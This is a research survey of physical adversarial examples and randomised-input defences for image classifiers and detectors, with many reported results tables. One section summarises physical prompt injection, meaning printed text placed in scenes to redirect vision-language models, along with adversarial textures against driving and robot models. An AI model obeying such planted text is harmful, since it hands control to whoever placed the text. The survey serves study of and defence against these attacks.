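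A camera captures less detail from farther away. At three times the distance, the sign covers a ninth as many pixels, so each pixel averages over nine times as much of the print, and fine patterns can cancel out almost completely.

As the camera moves around a solid object, part of the pattern disappears from view and the light on the rest changes. Athalye and colleagues also found that even state-of-the-art commercial 3D printing produced significant colour errors, which varied from print to print. The camera therefore records a somewhat different perturbation from the one the attacker calculated.

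### The dispute of 2017

Because of these changes, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that adversarial examples might pose little threat to self-driving cars. They perturbed photographs of stop signs with three ordinary attacks: the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version similar to PGD, and L-BFGS, which searches for a small perturbation that changes the output. None of these attacks was designed for a moving camera. Lu and colleagues allowed large perturbations so that the result would be more convincing if the attacks failed.

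They printed 100 signs in each version on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The table shows how often YOLO, a network that locates and labels objects, detected the stop sign.

| Printed sign | Detected from 0.5 m | Detected from 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack more than halved the detection rate at 0.5 metres, so its perturbations often survived printing. At 1.5 metres it had almost no effect, but YOLO missed 72% of the unperturbed signs at that distance, which makes this a poor test of whether distance protects a detector that works well.

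Distance doesn't always weaken an attack either. Lu and colleagues also used 30 signs to make perturbations against a traffic-sign classifier, then tested the prints on YOLO. Those made with the fast gradient sign method lowered YOLO's detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues suggest that the perturbations made for this classifier were coarser, so they were easier to pick up from farther away.

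For a more realistic test, Lu and colleagues attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely mislabelled the perturbed signs. In one case it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. The researchers argue that a car could take a majority vote over the frames, since a perturbation that works only at certain distances would cause errors in only some of them.

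They acknowledge that they had much less evidence about angle. In a small laboratory test, YOLO labelled one perturbed sign as a toilet from a single angle, about 20 cm away. They also say that their attack on the detector was not ideal, because a lot of optimisation went into changing outputs unrelated to stop signs.

Athalye replied the following week. He agreed that ordinary adversarial examples fail when the image changes, but showed that examples optimised over random rotations, shifts and rescaling keep working. He tested them on Inception v3, an image classifier, not on a detector in a car.

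The two sets of results are compatible because Lu and colleagues tested perturbations optimised for one view, while Athalye tested perturbations optimised for many. Despite their paper's title, Lu and colleagues limited their claim to the methods then in use, and asked whether anyone could make examples that work under most viewing conditions. Athalye did so for a classifier, but whether the same could be done for a detector on a moving vehicle remained open. A majority vote across frames would offer little protection against a perturbation that works in most of them.

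In December, three of the four researchers behind the original claim reported a stronger attack on detectors. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented examples that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, another standard detector. The examples generalised well across digital image sequences, and some worked as physical objects, but they needed large perturbations.

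### Optimising the surface of a 3D object

To make an object adversarial from many viewpoints, Athalye and colleagues changed its texture, the colour pattern that covers its surface, and left its shape alone. They then applied EOT with rendered views of the object in place of rotated images. If x is the texture as a list of pixel values, a simple renderer produces, for one pose, lighting condition and background,

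rendered view = Mx + b

Each row of the matrix M holds the weights that combine texture pixels into one pixel of the view. The list b holds whatever doesn't depend on the texture, such as the background.

Suppose one pixel of the view falls between four texture pixels with values of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and their weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The weighted sum is 0.60. If dim light halves the brightness and haze adds 0.05, the pixel becomes 0.35. The dim light halves the weights in that pixel's row of M, and the haze adds 0.05 to its entry in b.

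Perspective fits the same formula. It affects which texture pixels contribute to each pixel of the view, but the renderer works this out from the pose before it combines any colours. For a fixed pose, the result is still a weighted sum. (The formula leaves out some real effects, such as overexposure, where a pixel stays white even if the texture gets brighter.)

Adding a perturbation δ to the texture therefore changes the view by Mδ, just as adding δ to an image changes the rotated image by R_θ(δ). The gradient calculation and the averaging are the same as for rotation, with M in place of R_θ.

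Texture pixels on the hidden side have zero weight in M, so they receive no gradient from that pose. The front and back of an object use different texture pixels, so the attacker can optimise each for the views in which it appears. This makes one part of the problem easier than it is for a rotated flat image, where the attacker has to optimise nearly every pixel for every angle.

The renderer has to recompute M and b for every new pose, which takes a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues averaged across 40 views at each step but reused up to 32 of them from the previous step.

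Their simulated test used ten 3D models, with 20 random target labels for each. They rendered the finished texture for each of the 200 object–target pairs in 100 new random poses. On average, Inception v3 gave the target label in 83.4% of views and the correct label in 1.1%. With the original textures, it gave the target label in 0.01% and the correct label in 68.8%.

With 100 poses per pair, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across pairs. The actual figure was 21.7, so some pairs were much harder than others. Most textures were highly effective, but a minority did far worse than average.

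### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle with "rifle" as its target label and a baseball with "espresso". They added random changes in lighting, camera noise and colour to the optimisation, as a rough model of what printing and photography would do. They took 100 photographs of each object:

| Object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
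|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The classifier labelled unperturbed prints of both objects correctly in every photograph, so the textures almost certainly caused these errors. Many of the other wrong labels were close in meaning to the target label. "Revolver" and "holster" were common for the turtle, and "coffee" and "bakery" were common for the baseball.

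However, Athalye and colleagues chose the viewpoints by hand, walking around the objects and moving them up and down, and they say the viewpoints were not random. The percentages are therefore success rates for these photographs, not for a defined range of angles. The counts also don't show whether the 18 turtle photographs that missed the target were spread around the object or came mostly from one side.

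The hand-chosen views may have been easier to classify than random ones. The classifier correctly identified all the unperturbed prints but only 68.8% of the original simulated views, although the simulations also covered eight other objects.

The turtle is better evidence about angle than about distance. The simulated camera's distance varied by only a fifth during optimisation, from 2.5 to 3.0 units, whereas Lu and colleagues moved their camera three times as far away. So the turtle doesn't settle their argument that distance weakens a perturbation.

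### Printed patches at measured angles

Recent tests of adversarial patches record the camera's position more carefully. *AdvScene* attached printed patches to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book. It photographed each from about 305 viewpoints on average. The attacks were targeted and white-box, against a vision transformer. *AdvScene* reports these success rates:

| Distance from camera | Viewing angle below 15° | 15° to 45° | Above 45° |
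|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | Not reported |

The attack almost never worked from steep angles up close, but between 1 and 3 metres, steep views had the highest success rate of all. This is possibly because each figure pools photographs from different scenes, and more of the photographs in that group may show objects that were easier to attack. The table therefore doesn't give a single angle at which printed patches stop working.

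The same experiment shows that digital tests can be misleading. *AdvScene* warped a flat copy of each patch to match the camera's viewpoint and pasted it into a rendered image. For close, steep views, the success rate predicted this way was 59.9%, but the real rate was 0.2%. The overall prediction of 51.7% was still fairly close to the measured 45.3%, because errors in different groups partly cancelled out. Other digital tests that warp a patch to imitate a change of viewpoint, like the one by Lennon and colleagues, could overstate success in the same way.

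*AdvScene* got closer by reconstructing each scene in 3D and attaching the patch to the object's surface. It predicted no successes in close, steep views, but it overestimated success beyond 3 metres, where it predicted a rate of 42.2% for views within 15 degrees of frontal and the real rate was 24.7%.

In a larger set of reconstructed scenes, rolling the camera weakened the attack less than moving it sideways or farther away. Rolling is the movement most like R_θ, since it rotates the image and leaves the patch's shape and size almost unchanged. A patch that survives in-plane rotation may therefore still fail when the camera moves past it.

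EOT made a large difference in these simulations, where patches optimised without it worked almost nowhere beyond their original view. Widening the range of transformations helped up to a point, then gave inconsistent gains. Most of the benefit came from geometric changes such as rotation, scaling and perspective. Patches optimised only over blur, noise and compression, or only over lower camera quality, had almost no success from most viewpoints.

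### Newer detectors and whole surfaces

Ji and colleagues also tested printed versions of their patches, which detectors mistake for stop signs, on several newer detectors, including YOLOv10 and the transformer-based RT-DETR. They printed 25 patches per method on ordinary paper and photographed them beside a road at 15 angles, from −70 to 70 degrees. NDDA and MAGIC are existing methods that make patches with an image generator. "Angle term" marks versions that add the prompt term Ji and colleagues optimised over viewing angles.

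| Method | RT-DETR | YOLOv10 | Average over five detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| NDDA | 56.3% | 22.4% | 28.4% |
| NDDA with angle term | 69.9% | 42.2% | 51.8% |
| MAGIC | 42.7% | 9.6% | 22.7% |
| MAGIC with angle term | 89.6% | 55.7% | 65.9% |

Ji and colleagues used only YOLOv5 to learn the term, so the gains on RT-DETR and YOLOv10 also required transfer to unseen models. But these results are averages over the angles, so a patch could score 65.9% while failing at every steep angle. The generator's prompts also include phrases like "a blue square stop sign", so some patches may share real features with stop signs, which would make mistaking them for signs less surprising than mistaking a turtle for a rifle.

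A conventional adversarial patch failed at every angle on all five detectors. This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of printing, because the same kind of patch averaged only 5.5% success in Ji and colleagues' digital tests.

Other studies test patches that hide people from detectors, and their results also depend on angle. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports consistently high success when the wearer faces the camera and "acceptable" success at 30 degrees to either side. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) varies the horizontal and vertical viewing angles. Its patches, built from larger blocks of similar colour, mostly outperformed a standard patch, but the paper describes physical attacks as erratic and says lighting and losses during imaging may be the causes.

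Clothing can carry a pattern on every side of the body, so the pattern stays in view when a single patch would turn away from the camera. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) filmed a wearer through a full circle and tested several defended versions of Faster R-CNN. Averaged over all angles, the attack's success rate stayed above 20% against every defence at every distance. This casts doubt on the defences, but the clothes could still have failed at many angles.

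Some defences carry over to printed patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences on photographs of 30 types of patch, taken from 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles from −90 to 90 degrees and under five light levels. The patches could fool an undefended detector, but LGS and NAPGuard, two defences that find and suppress suspicious regions, effectively removed them. A third, PAD, did well in digital tests but worse on the photographs because it often misidentified people as patches.

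### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take images and text as input, and some now interpret scenes for vehicles, robots and wearable cameras. The clearest angle measurements for these models come from printed instructions rather than optimised perturbations. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) placed readable text in real scenes to change what a model does. Across GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Gemini models, the attacks succeeded 93–99% of the time at the best viewing angle tested and 9–31% of the time at the worst.

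Success rates were much lower on wearable devices. In *Devil in the Lens* (2026), success against GPT-4o ranged from 0% to 42.9%, depending most on distance but also on lighting, angle and where the text appeared. These attacks depend on the model reading the words, so they probably fail once the text is too small or too slanted to read. An optimised pattern can fail while it is still clearly visible, so the angles at which text works don't show which angles will work for a pattern. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also old models now.

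There is less evidence about how optimised patterns perform at different angles against these models. *PhysPatch* (2025) used EOT to make patches for multimodal driving models, then printed and photographed them in ten real scenes. It reports higher success than earlier attacks on several models. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers a whole vehicle with an adversarial texture and argues that this is more robust to changes of viewpoint than a patch. This is plausible, since some of the texture stays in view from every side.

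*Tex3D* (2026) applies the same idea to robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. It alters the textures of objects the robot handles, and uses EOT to help the attack carry over to physical objects. In three sets of results for one group of tasks, the untargeted attack raised failure rates from 11.8% to 81.1%, from 1.7% to 70.6% and from 2.3% to 68.9%, while random noise raised them by no more than 7 percentage points. The robot's view of an object changes during a task, so these rates suggest that the textures work across many views, but they don't give the attack's success rate at any particular angle.

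## Does randomly rotating the input protect a classifier?

Randomly rotating each image before classifying it stops many attacks that ignore the rotation, but barely hinders an attacker who plans for it. In the most direct test, the defence rotated images by up to 90 degrees in either direction. With only 50 gradient computations per image, an attack that accounted for the rotation still caused a misclassification 100% of the time, and produced a specific wrong label chosen in advance 99% of the time.

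### How the defence works

The defender rotates each incoming image x by a random angle θ before classifying it, returning C(R_θ(x)) instead of C(x). The attacker may know the range of angles but not which one will be drawn. Other versions of this defence resize, crop or blur the image at random, or apply several changes in a row.

A single random rotation can cause an error even on an unperturbed image, so the defender may classify several rotated copies and take a majority vote. Sitawarin and colleagues average the class probabilities instead, which worked better than a vote in their tests.

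Voting can help the attacker. Suppose a perturbation produces the same wrong label at 60% of angles and the correct label at the rest. The attack succeeds 60% of the time against one random angle, but about 98% of the time against a majority vote over 101 randomly rotated copies. If the perturbation works at only 40% of angles, the vote cuts its success rate from 40% to about 2%.

Without a vote, an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly, and a perturbation that works at 10% of angles has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) argues that randomness can make a defence worse. It converted several randomised defences into deterministic ones and found no loss of robustness, so their protection did not come from the randomness.

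### Why it stops attacks that ignore it

The best-known early defence of this kind resized images instead of rotating them. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), Xie, Zhang and colleagues resized each 299×299 photograph to a random size of up to 330×330, then padded it at random to 331×331. This gives 12,528 possible patterns and requires no retraining. With the defence added, four networks still correctly labelled 97.3% to 99.3% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs that they had all labelled correctly without it.

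They tested the defence against attackers who ignored it, attackers who optimised for one fixed pattern, and attackers who optimised for 21. The table shows accuracy on Inception v3. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack both look for a small perturbation that changes the label.

| Attack | No defence | Defence ignored | One fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
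| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
| Fast gradient sign, budget 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |

The defence was much more effective against the two attacks that minimise δ, probably because even small changes to the image can undo them. Enlarging the image from 330 to 331 pixels raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 2.6% to 97.8%. The fast gradient sign method uses its whole perturbation budget, and the defence recovered much less accuracy against it.

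The defence, combined with an adversarially trained network, came second out of 107 entries in a 2017 competition. The combination scored 0.924, compared with 0.773 for the network alone.

### Why an informed attacker faces a familiar problem

An attacker who knows about the random rotation wants a perturbation δ that works at whatever angle the defender draws. This is the same problem as untargeted EOT, except that the defender chooses the distribution of angles. δ doesn't have to work at every angle. If it fails over 1% of the range, it fails on about 1% of random draws.

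Xie and colleagues thought that attacking all 12,528 patterns together would be "computationally impossible". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed that this wasn't necessary. Its EOT attack drew new random patterns at each step and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Targeted success was 100%, even when an image had to fool the classifier ten times out of ten. According to the paper, the attack on 21 fixed patterns had overfitted to them. EOT also defeated a defence that cropped and rescaled images at random.

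*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) tested three randomised defences and likewise found that attacks designed for them defeated all three. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) explains that a perturbation that works consistently over a moderate number of random choices often works on new ones too, so the number of possible transformations is a poor guide to a defence's strength.

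The attacker may not even need several samples per step. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) repeated the attack on random resizing with one pattern per step and reached 100% success after 200 gradient computations, compared with 30,000 for the original attack. They describe this as an attack without EOT, but the run still averages over the randomness because each step draws a new pattern.

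They then tested random rotation itself on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with rotations of up to 90 degrees either way and a budget of 8/255:

| Steps | Angles per step | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 100% | 99.0% |
| 50 | 1 | 100% | 99.0% |

The range is four times as wide as the one Athalye and colleagues used for photographs. However, in their main experiments, Gao and colleagues judged success by a majority vote over 500 random copies. If they did the same here, a perturbation could fail at many angles and still count as a success.

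### The defender's dilemma

Random rotation can stop a perturbation only if the classifier's response to the perturbed image changes with the angle. But to stay accurate on clean images, the classifier has to give an unperturbed photograph the same label at every angle the defence might use. The usual solution is to train it on rotated images, which makes it more nearly invariant to rotation. An exactly invariant classifier would get no protection from random rotation, because every perturbation that worked on the upright image would work at every angle.

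Gao and colleagues illustrate this with points on a line. Two classes have labels +1 and −1, and their points follow normal distributions centred on +1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier returns the sign of the point x, and the attacker can move x by up to ε. The defence adds a random shift with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of σ. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give these results:

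| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct labels that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift, no retraining | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, after retraining | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Retrained, with a vote over many copies | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the share of correct labels that survive an attack. By that measure, the defence helps at first, then loses its advantage as retraining and voting restore clean accuracy. But accuracy under attack (last column) never exceeds that of the undefended classifier. The defence improves the survival rate partly because it misclassifies some vulnerable inputs before the attack begins, so the attacker has fewer correct labels to change.

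They proved that in this setting, greater invariance always weakens the defence. A result about points on a line may not hold for photographs, so they also tested networks on Imagenette, with up to six random transformations per image. Fine-tuning on transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

Such a defence could in principle avoid the dilemma if the classifier responded consistently to clean images and inconsistently to perturbed ones. Gao and colleagues suggest this as a goal for future defences. Training on rotated images doesn't produce that difference by itself.

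### Combining many transformations

A defender can combine many random transformations if a single one is too easy for an attacker to plan for. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) proposed BaRT, which draws on 25 transformations, in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*. BaRT picks several, sets the strength of each at random, and applies them in random order. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming and colour changes among the transformations.

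The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the number of possible sequences of k transformations chosen from n as n!/(n − k)!. Choosing ten from 25 allows about 12 trillion sequences, not counting the different strengths of each transformation.

Raff and colleagues reported accuracy under attack up to 24 times that of earlier work. According to a summary by NVIDIA, top-5 accuracy under attack was 57.1%, and targeted attacks never succeeded against ten transformations.

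Sitawarin and colleagues found that these results relied on a weak attack. Some of BaRT's transformations have no useful gradient, so the original attack trained a small network to imitate each transformation and used that network's gradient. They rebuilt BaRT on Imagenette and compared this approach with two others, using a budget of 16/255 and 40 steps:

| How the attack computes gradients | Accuracy, nearly all transformations | Accuracy, differentiable transformations only |
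|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Imitation networks for most transformations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| As if each transformation changed nothing | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradients where they exist | 25.2% | 26.1% |

Attacks that used the imitation networks were less effective than attacks that ignored the transformations when computing the gradient. One likely reason is that each output pixel of these networks could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away. That is too few to imitate a large rotation. If an image is turned by 30 degrees, for example, a pixel that is 100 pixels from the centre moves about 52 pixels. But an attacker doesn't need to imitate a rotation, because the rotation's exact gradient is easy to compute.

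They then built the strongest defence they could from 33 transformations, including rotation, and used an automated search to tune how often and how strongly to apply each one. The table compares this defence, under their improved attack, with two forms of adversarial training:

| Classifier | Imagenette, clean | Imagenette, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.4% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
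| Random transformations | 89.0% | 6.3% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
| Random transformations with adversarial training | 88.8% | 8.7% | 80.7% | 41.3% |
| Adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues | 78.3% | 37.1% | 81.9% | 45.3% |
| TRADES, another form of adversarial training | 87.4% | 33.2% | 81.3% | 46.9% |

On CIFAR-10, random transformations gave some real protection, but adversarial training gave more at about the same clean accuracy. Combining the two barely helped on Imagenette. The improved attack needs more than 1,000 steps to approach full strength, and Sitawarin and colleagues could run only 50 during training, so the network learned from weak examples.

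Training can also use perturbations that survive transformations. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports that this improved robustness over standard adversarial training by 3.7% on CIFAR-10 and 1.1% on a reduced version of ImageNet. These gains are small, but they don't depend on hiding a random choice from the attacker.

In November 2022, after the new evaluation, *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* still called BaRT one of the few defences to withstand attacks designed for it. It gave this as a reason for including BaRT in its tests, not as a result. In 2025, *DRIFT* found that BaRT's accuracy fell below 10% on Inception v3 and on DeiT-S, a vision transformer, at a perturbation budget of only 4/255.

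*DRIFT* reports 60.2% accuracy for its own randomised defence on another network, under a 40-step PGD attack with EOT. Given how many steps Sitawarin and colleagues needed, a longer attack could lower that figure considerably.

### Does the defence make attacks harder or more expensive?

Defenders often reply that randomness at least makes an attack take more computation. *MOAT* (2026) makes this argument for random resizing, which it uses against perturbations that slow down vision transformers. An attacker who knows about the resizing would need EOT, which takes several model evaluations per gradient. *MOAT* also acknowledges that too much randomness can reduce clean accuracy.

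*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* rejects the time an attack takes as a measure of robustness. If two defences fail equally often, but an attack takes one second against one and ten seconds against the other, the second is no more robust. This is reasonable if the attacker has time to prepare, but speed may still matter to someone who has to attack thousands of images.

The attacker seems to need little extra computation for rotation alone, since fifty gradient computations are no more than many ordinary attacks use. Mixed transformations need more, because 1,000 steps with ten samples each take 10,000 gradient computations. Voting also adds computation for the defender, who has to classify every copy of every incoming image, attacked or not.

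A stronger argument for random rotation is that a perturbation generally has to be larger to work across a wide range of angles. Random rotation could therefore stop some attacks with very small perturbation budgets. Gao and colleagues tested rotation only at a budget of 8/255, so their results don't show how much protection remains at 1/255 or 2/255.

### Using rotation to detect attacks

The defender can compare several rotated copies and reject the image if their labels or confidence scores differ too much, instead of taking the label from one randomly rotated copy. The detector described earlier, which compared confidence before and after small rotations, caught about four-fifths of adversarial images.

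Detection can be harder for an attacker to beat than random rotation. To pass a strict check, the perturbed image must get the same wrong label at every angle the detector tries. If a perturbation produces the target label at 96.4% of angles and the detector tries ten random ones, all ten copies get the target label only about 69% of the time.

But an attacker who optimises over the detector's angles can remove much of the disagreement between labels that it relies on. In Athalye and colleagues' experiment on 1,000 photographs, perturbed images received their target label more often (96.4%) than unperturbed images kept their true label (70.0%). Some of the unperturbed images probably received the same wrong label every time, so 70.0% understates their consistency. Even so, a detector that rejected every image whose label changed might well have rejected more unperturbed images than perturbed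 ones.

Smaller rotations would cause fewer false alarms. They would also give the attacker a narrower range to cover.

### Where random transformations still help

The defence is more useful against attackers who can't compute gradients and can make only a few queries. Gao and colleagues say the randomness then acts as noise in the attacker's search. But when Xiang and colleagues tested query attacks, random resizing stopped most of those that started from the original image, but not most of those that started from a perturbation built on a substitute model. The protection therefore depends on the attacker having no good substitute model.

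An attacker with more queries can average out some of the noise. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested this on CIFAR-10 with Square, an attack that needs only the classifier's scores, by repeating each query up to ten times and averaging the results. The attack succeeded almost 80% of the time against one randomised defence and 70% against two others. The paper's own defence, which randomly rescales the scores, reduced the success rate by at least about 45%. The same averaging would work against random angles, although these experiments did not involve rotating images.

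Attacks that rely entirely on transfer from another model, without queries, also do badly against random resizing, though the resizing may contribute little to this. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), two older transfer attacks succeeded 8.0% and 12.0% of the time against this defence, compared with 9.4% and 12.8% against an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 without it. Xie and colleagues used that network in their competition entry. If the 2025 test also used it with random resizing, the resizing lowered the success rate by only about one percentage point.

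More complex randomness can be harder to attack. When Gao and colleagues added strong random noise to ImageNet photographs, targeted attacks using 1,000 gradient computations succeeded only 40.3% of the time, even with ten samples per step.

Diffusion-based defences, which use an image generator to remove perturbations, make many random choices for each image. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) measured how closely attack directions matched across different random choices. Using EOT raised the correlation only from 0.08 to 0.17. The attacker optimises over one set of random choices and the defender then draws another, so the paper compares EOT to a transfer attack. A random rotation also changes between the attack and the test, but it involves only one random number, and the attacker can sample its range densely.

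## What does a classifier pay in clean accuracy for tolerating rotation?

Training a classifier to tolerate rotation usually lowers its clean accuracy only slightly. On CIFAR-10, the better training methods lower it by one or two percentage points and raise accuracy at the most harmful angle from about 25% to over 80%. On photographs of house numbers, they do not lower clean accuracy at all. Larger losses occur mainly with plain augmentation on ImageNet, which lowered clean accuracy by ten points in one experiment, and with training for provable tolerance.

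Clean accuracy is measured on upright, unperturbed images. Accuracy under rotation is measured on rotated, unperturbed images, and accuracy under perturbation is measured on images with an added δ. Of the three, only accuracy under rotation improves consistently when a classifier is trained for rotation.

### Measuring tolerance with a spatial attack

Engstrom and colleagues measure tolerance by looking for a harmful combination of rotation (up to 30 degrees either way) and shift (up to about 10% of the image size). They search in three ways:

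- Grid search tries 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations per image.
- Worst-of-k draws k random combinations and keeps the most harmful.
- Gradient search starts from a random combination and takes 200 steps, changing the angle and shifts to increase the loss.

The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained classifiers under each search.

| Transformation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
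|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random combination | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| Gradient search | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid search | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 steps of gradient search lowered accuracy about as much as one random draw, because the loss is uneven. On an ImageNet classifier trained with rotated images, gradient search left accuracy at 66.05%, slightly above the clean accuracy of 65.96%. Grid search reduced it to 32.90%, so a researcher who relied on gradient search would have badly overestimated the classifier's tolerance.

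The angles that fool a classifier don't form one continuous range. It may classify an image correctly at 10 and 20 degrees but incorrectly at 15.

### Training on rotated images

The simplest remedy is augmentation, which applies a random rotation and shift to every training image. Worst-of-ten training uses the most harmful of ten random combinations instead, and takes roughly six times as long as ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues report these results for rotation alone:

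| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, random angle | Accuracy, most harmful angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 99.31% | 95.68% | 70.98% |
| MNIST | Augmentation | 99.53% | 99.34% | 98.23% |
| MNIST | Worst of ten | 99.48% | 99.39% | 98.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.62% | 75.36% | 24.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | Augmentation | 90.02% | 91.14% | 76.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | Worst of ten | 91.34% | 92.33% | 81.82% |
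| ImageNet | Ordinary | 75.96% | 67.90% | 44.98% |
| ImageNet | Augmentation | 65.96% | 69.28% | 47.25% |
| ImageNet | Worst of ten | 76.14% | 73.74% | 61.06% |

Worst-of-ten training is better than augmentation on almost every measure. The difference is largest on ImageNet, where augmentation lost ten points of clean accuracy and gained only about two points at the most harmful angle, while worst-of-ten training lost no clean accuracy and gained 16 points at that angle.

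On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the augmented classifiers are more accurate on randomly rotated images than on upright ones. One possible reason is that augmentation transforms every training image, so the classifier almost never trains on an upright photograph without black corners. Engstrom and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a black border around every image, including upright ones. Augmentation then lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.4 points instead of 2.6, which fits this explanation, but it still lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by 9 points. Worst-of-ten training also transforms every image, yet it didn't lower clean accuracy on ImageNet, so the loss there seems to come from how augmentation trains the classifier rather than from rotation tolerance.

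A majority vote over several randomly transformed copies of the input protects the classifier further. Combined with worst-of-ten training, it raised accuracy under the full grid search to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. The vote works well because a spatial attack needs only one angle that the classifier gets wrong, and the classifier is still right at many of the angles around it.

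### Penalising changes in the prediction

Augmentation teaches a classifier to label each turned image correctly, but doesn't directly require it to give the upright and turned versions the same scores. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, add this requirement to the training loss. In one version, they minimise

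L(x′, y) + λ · D(f(x′), f(x))

where x′ is a harmful rotated and shifted copy of x, f gives the classifier's predicted probabilities, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. A larger λ puts more weight on consistency.

They compared this method with rotation-equivariant networks on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. "Grid" is accuracy under the same kind of search over 775 combinations of rotations and shifts.

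| Method | SVHN, clean | SVHN, grid | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.48% | 18.85% | 92.11% | 9.52% |
| Augmentation | 93.97% | 82.60% | 89.93% | 58.29% |
| Augmentation with penalty | 96.16% | 90.69% | 89.33% | 73.50% |
| Worst of ten | 96.03% | 90.35% | 91.76% | 71.17% |
| Worst of ten with penalty | 96.13% | 92.71% | 90.41% | 77.47% |
| Equivariant network | 96.07% | 25.12% | 93.39% | 16.85% |
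| Equivariant network with augmentation | 95.05% | 84.9% | 93.08% | 71.64% |

On SVHN, the penalty improved grid accuracy, and clean accuracy stayed above the ordinary level. On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to worst-of-ten training raised grid accuracy by 6.3 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.35 points. Yang and colleagues chose λ by grid accuracy on the test set, which slightly inflates the results for the penalised versions, but they report gains over a wide range of λ.

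They also prove that a classifier can tolerate rotation without losing clean accuracy if turning an image within the allowed range never changes how likely each label is. The best prediction for one version of the image is then the best for every version, so a classifier that gives them all that prediction can be optimal on both upright and turned images. The condition holds for digits turned by up to 30 degrees, but not for a half turn, which makes a 6 look like a 9. If the data also contain every turned version of each image, the classifier with the lowest clean loss has to be invariant, so learning to tolerate rotation should improve clean accuracy. Clean accuracy did rise on SVHN, which consists of house numbers photographed at many tilts.

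The proof assumes unlimited data, a network that can represent any invariant function, and rotations that lose no information. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image doesn't normally change what it shows, so the small drop in clean accuracy on that dataset probably comes from limited data, imperfect training or details lost in the rotation.

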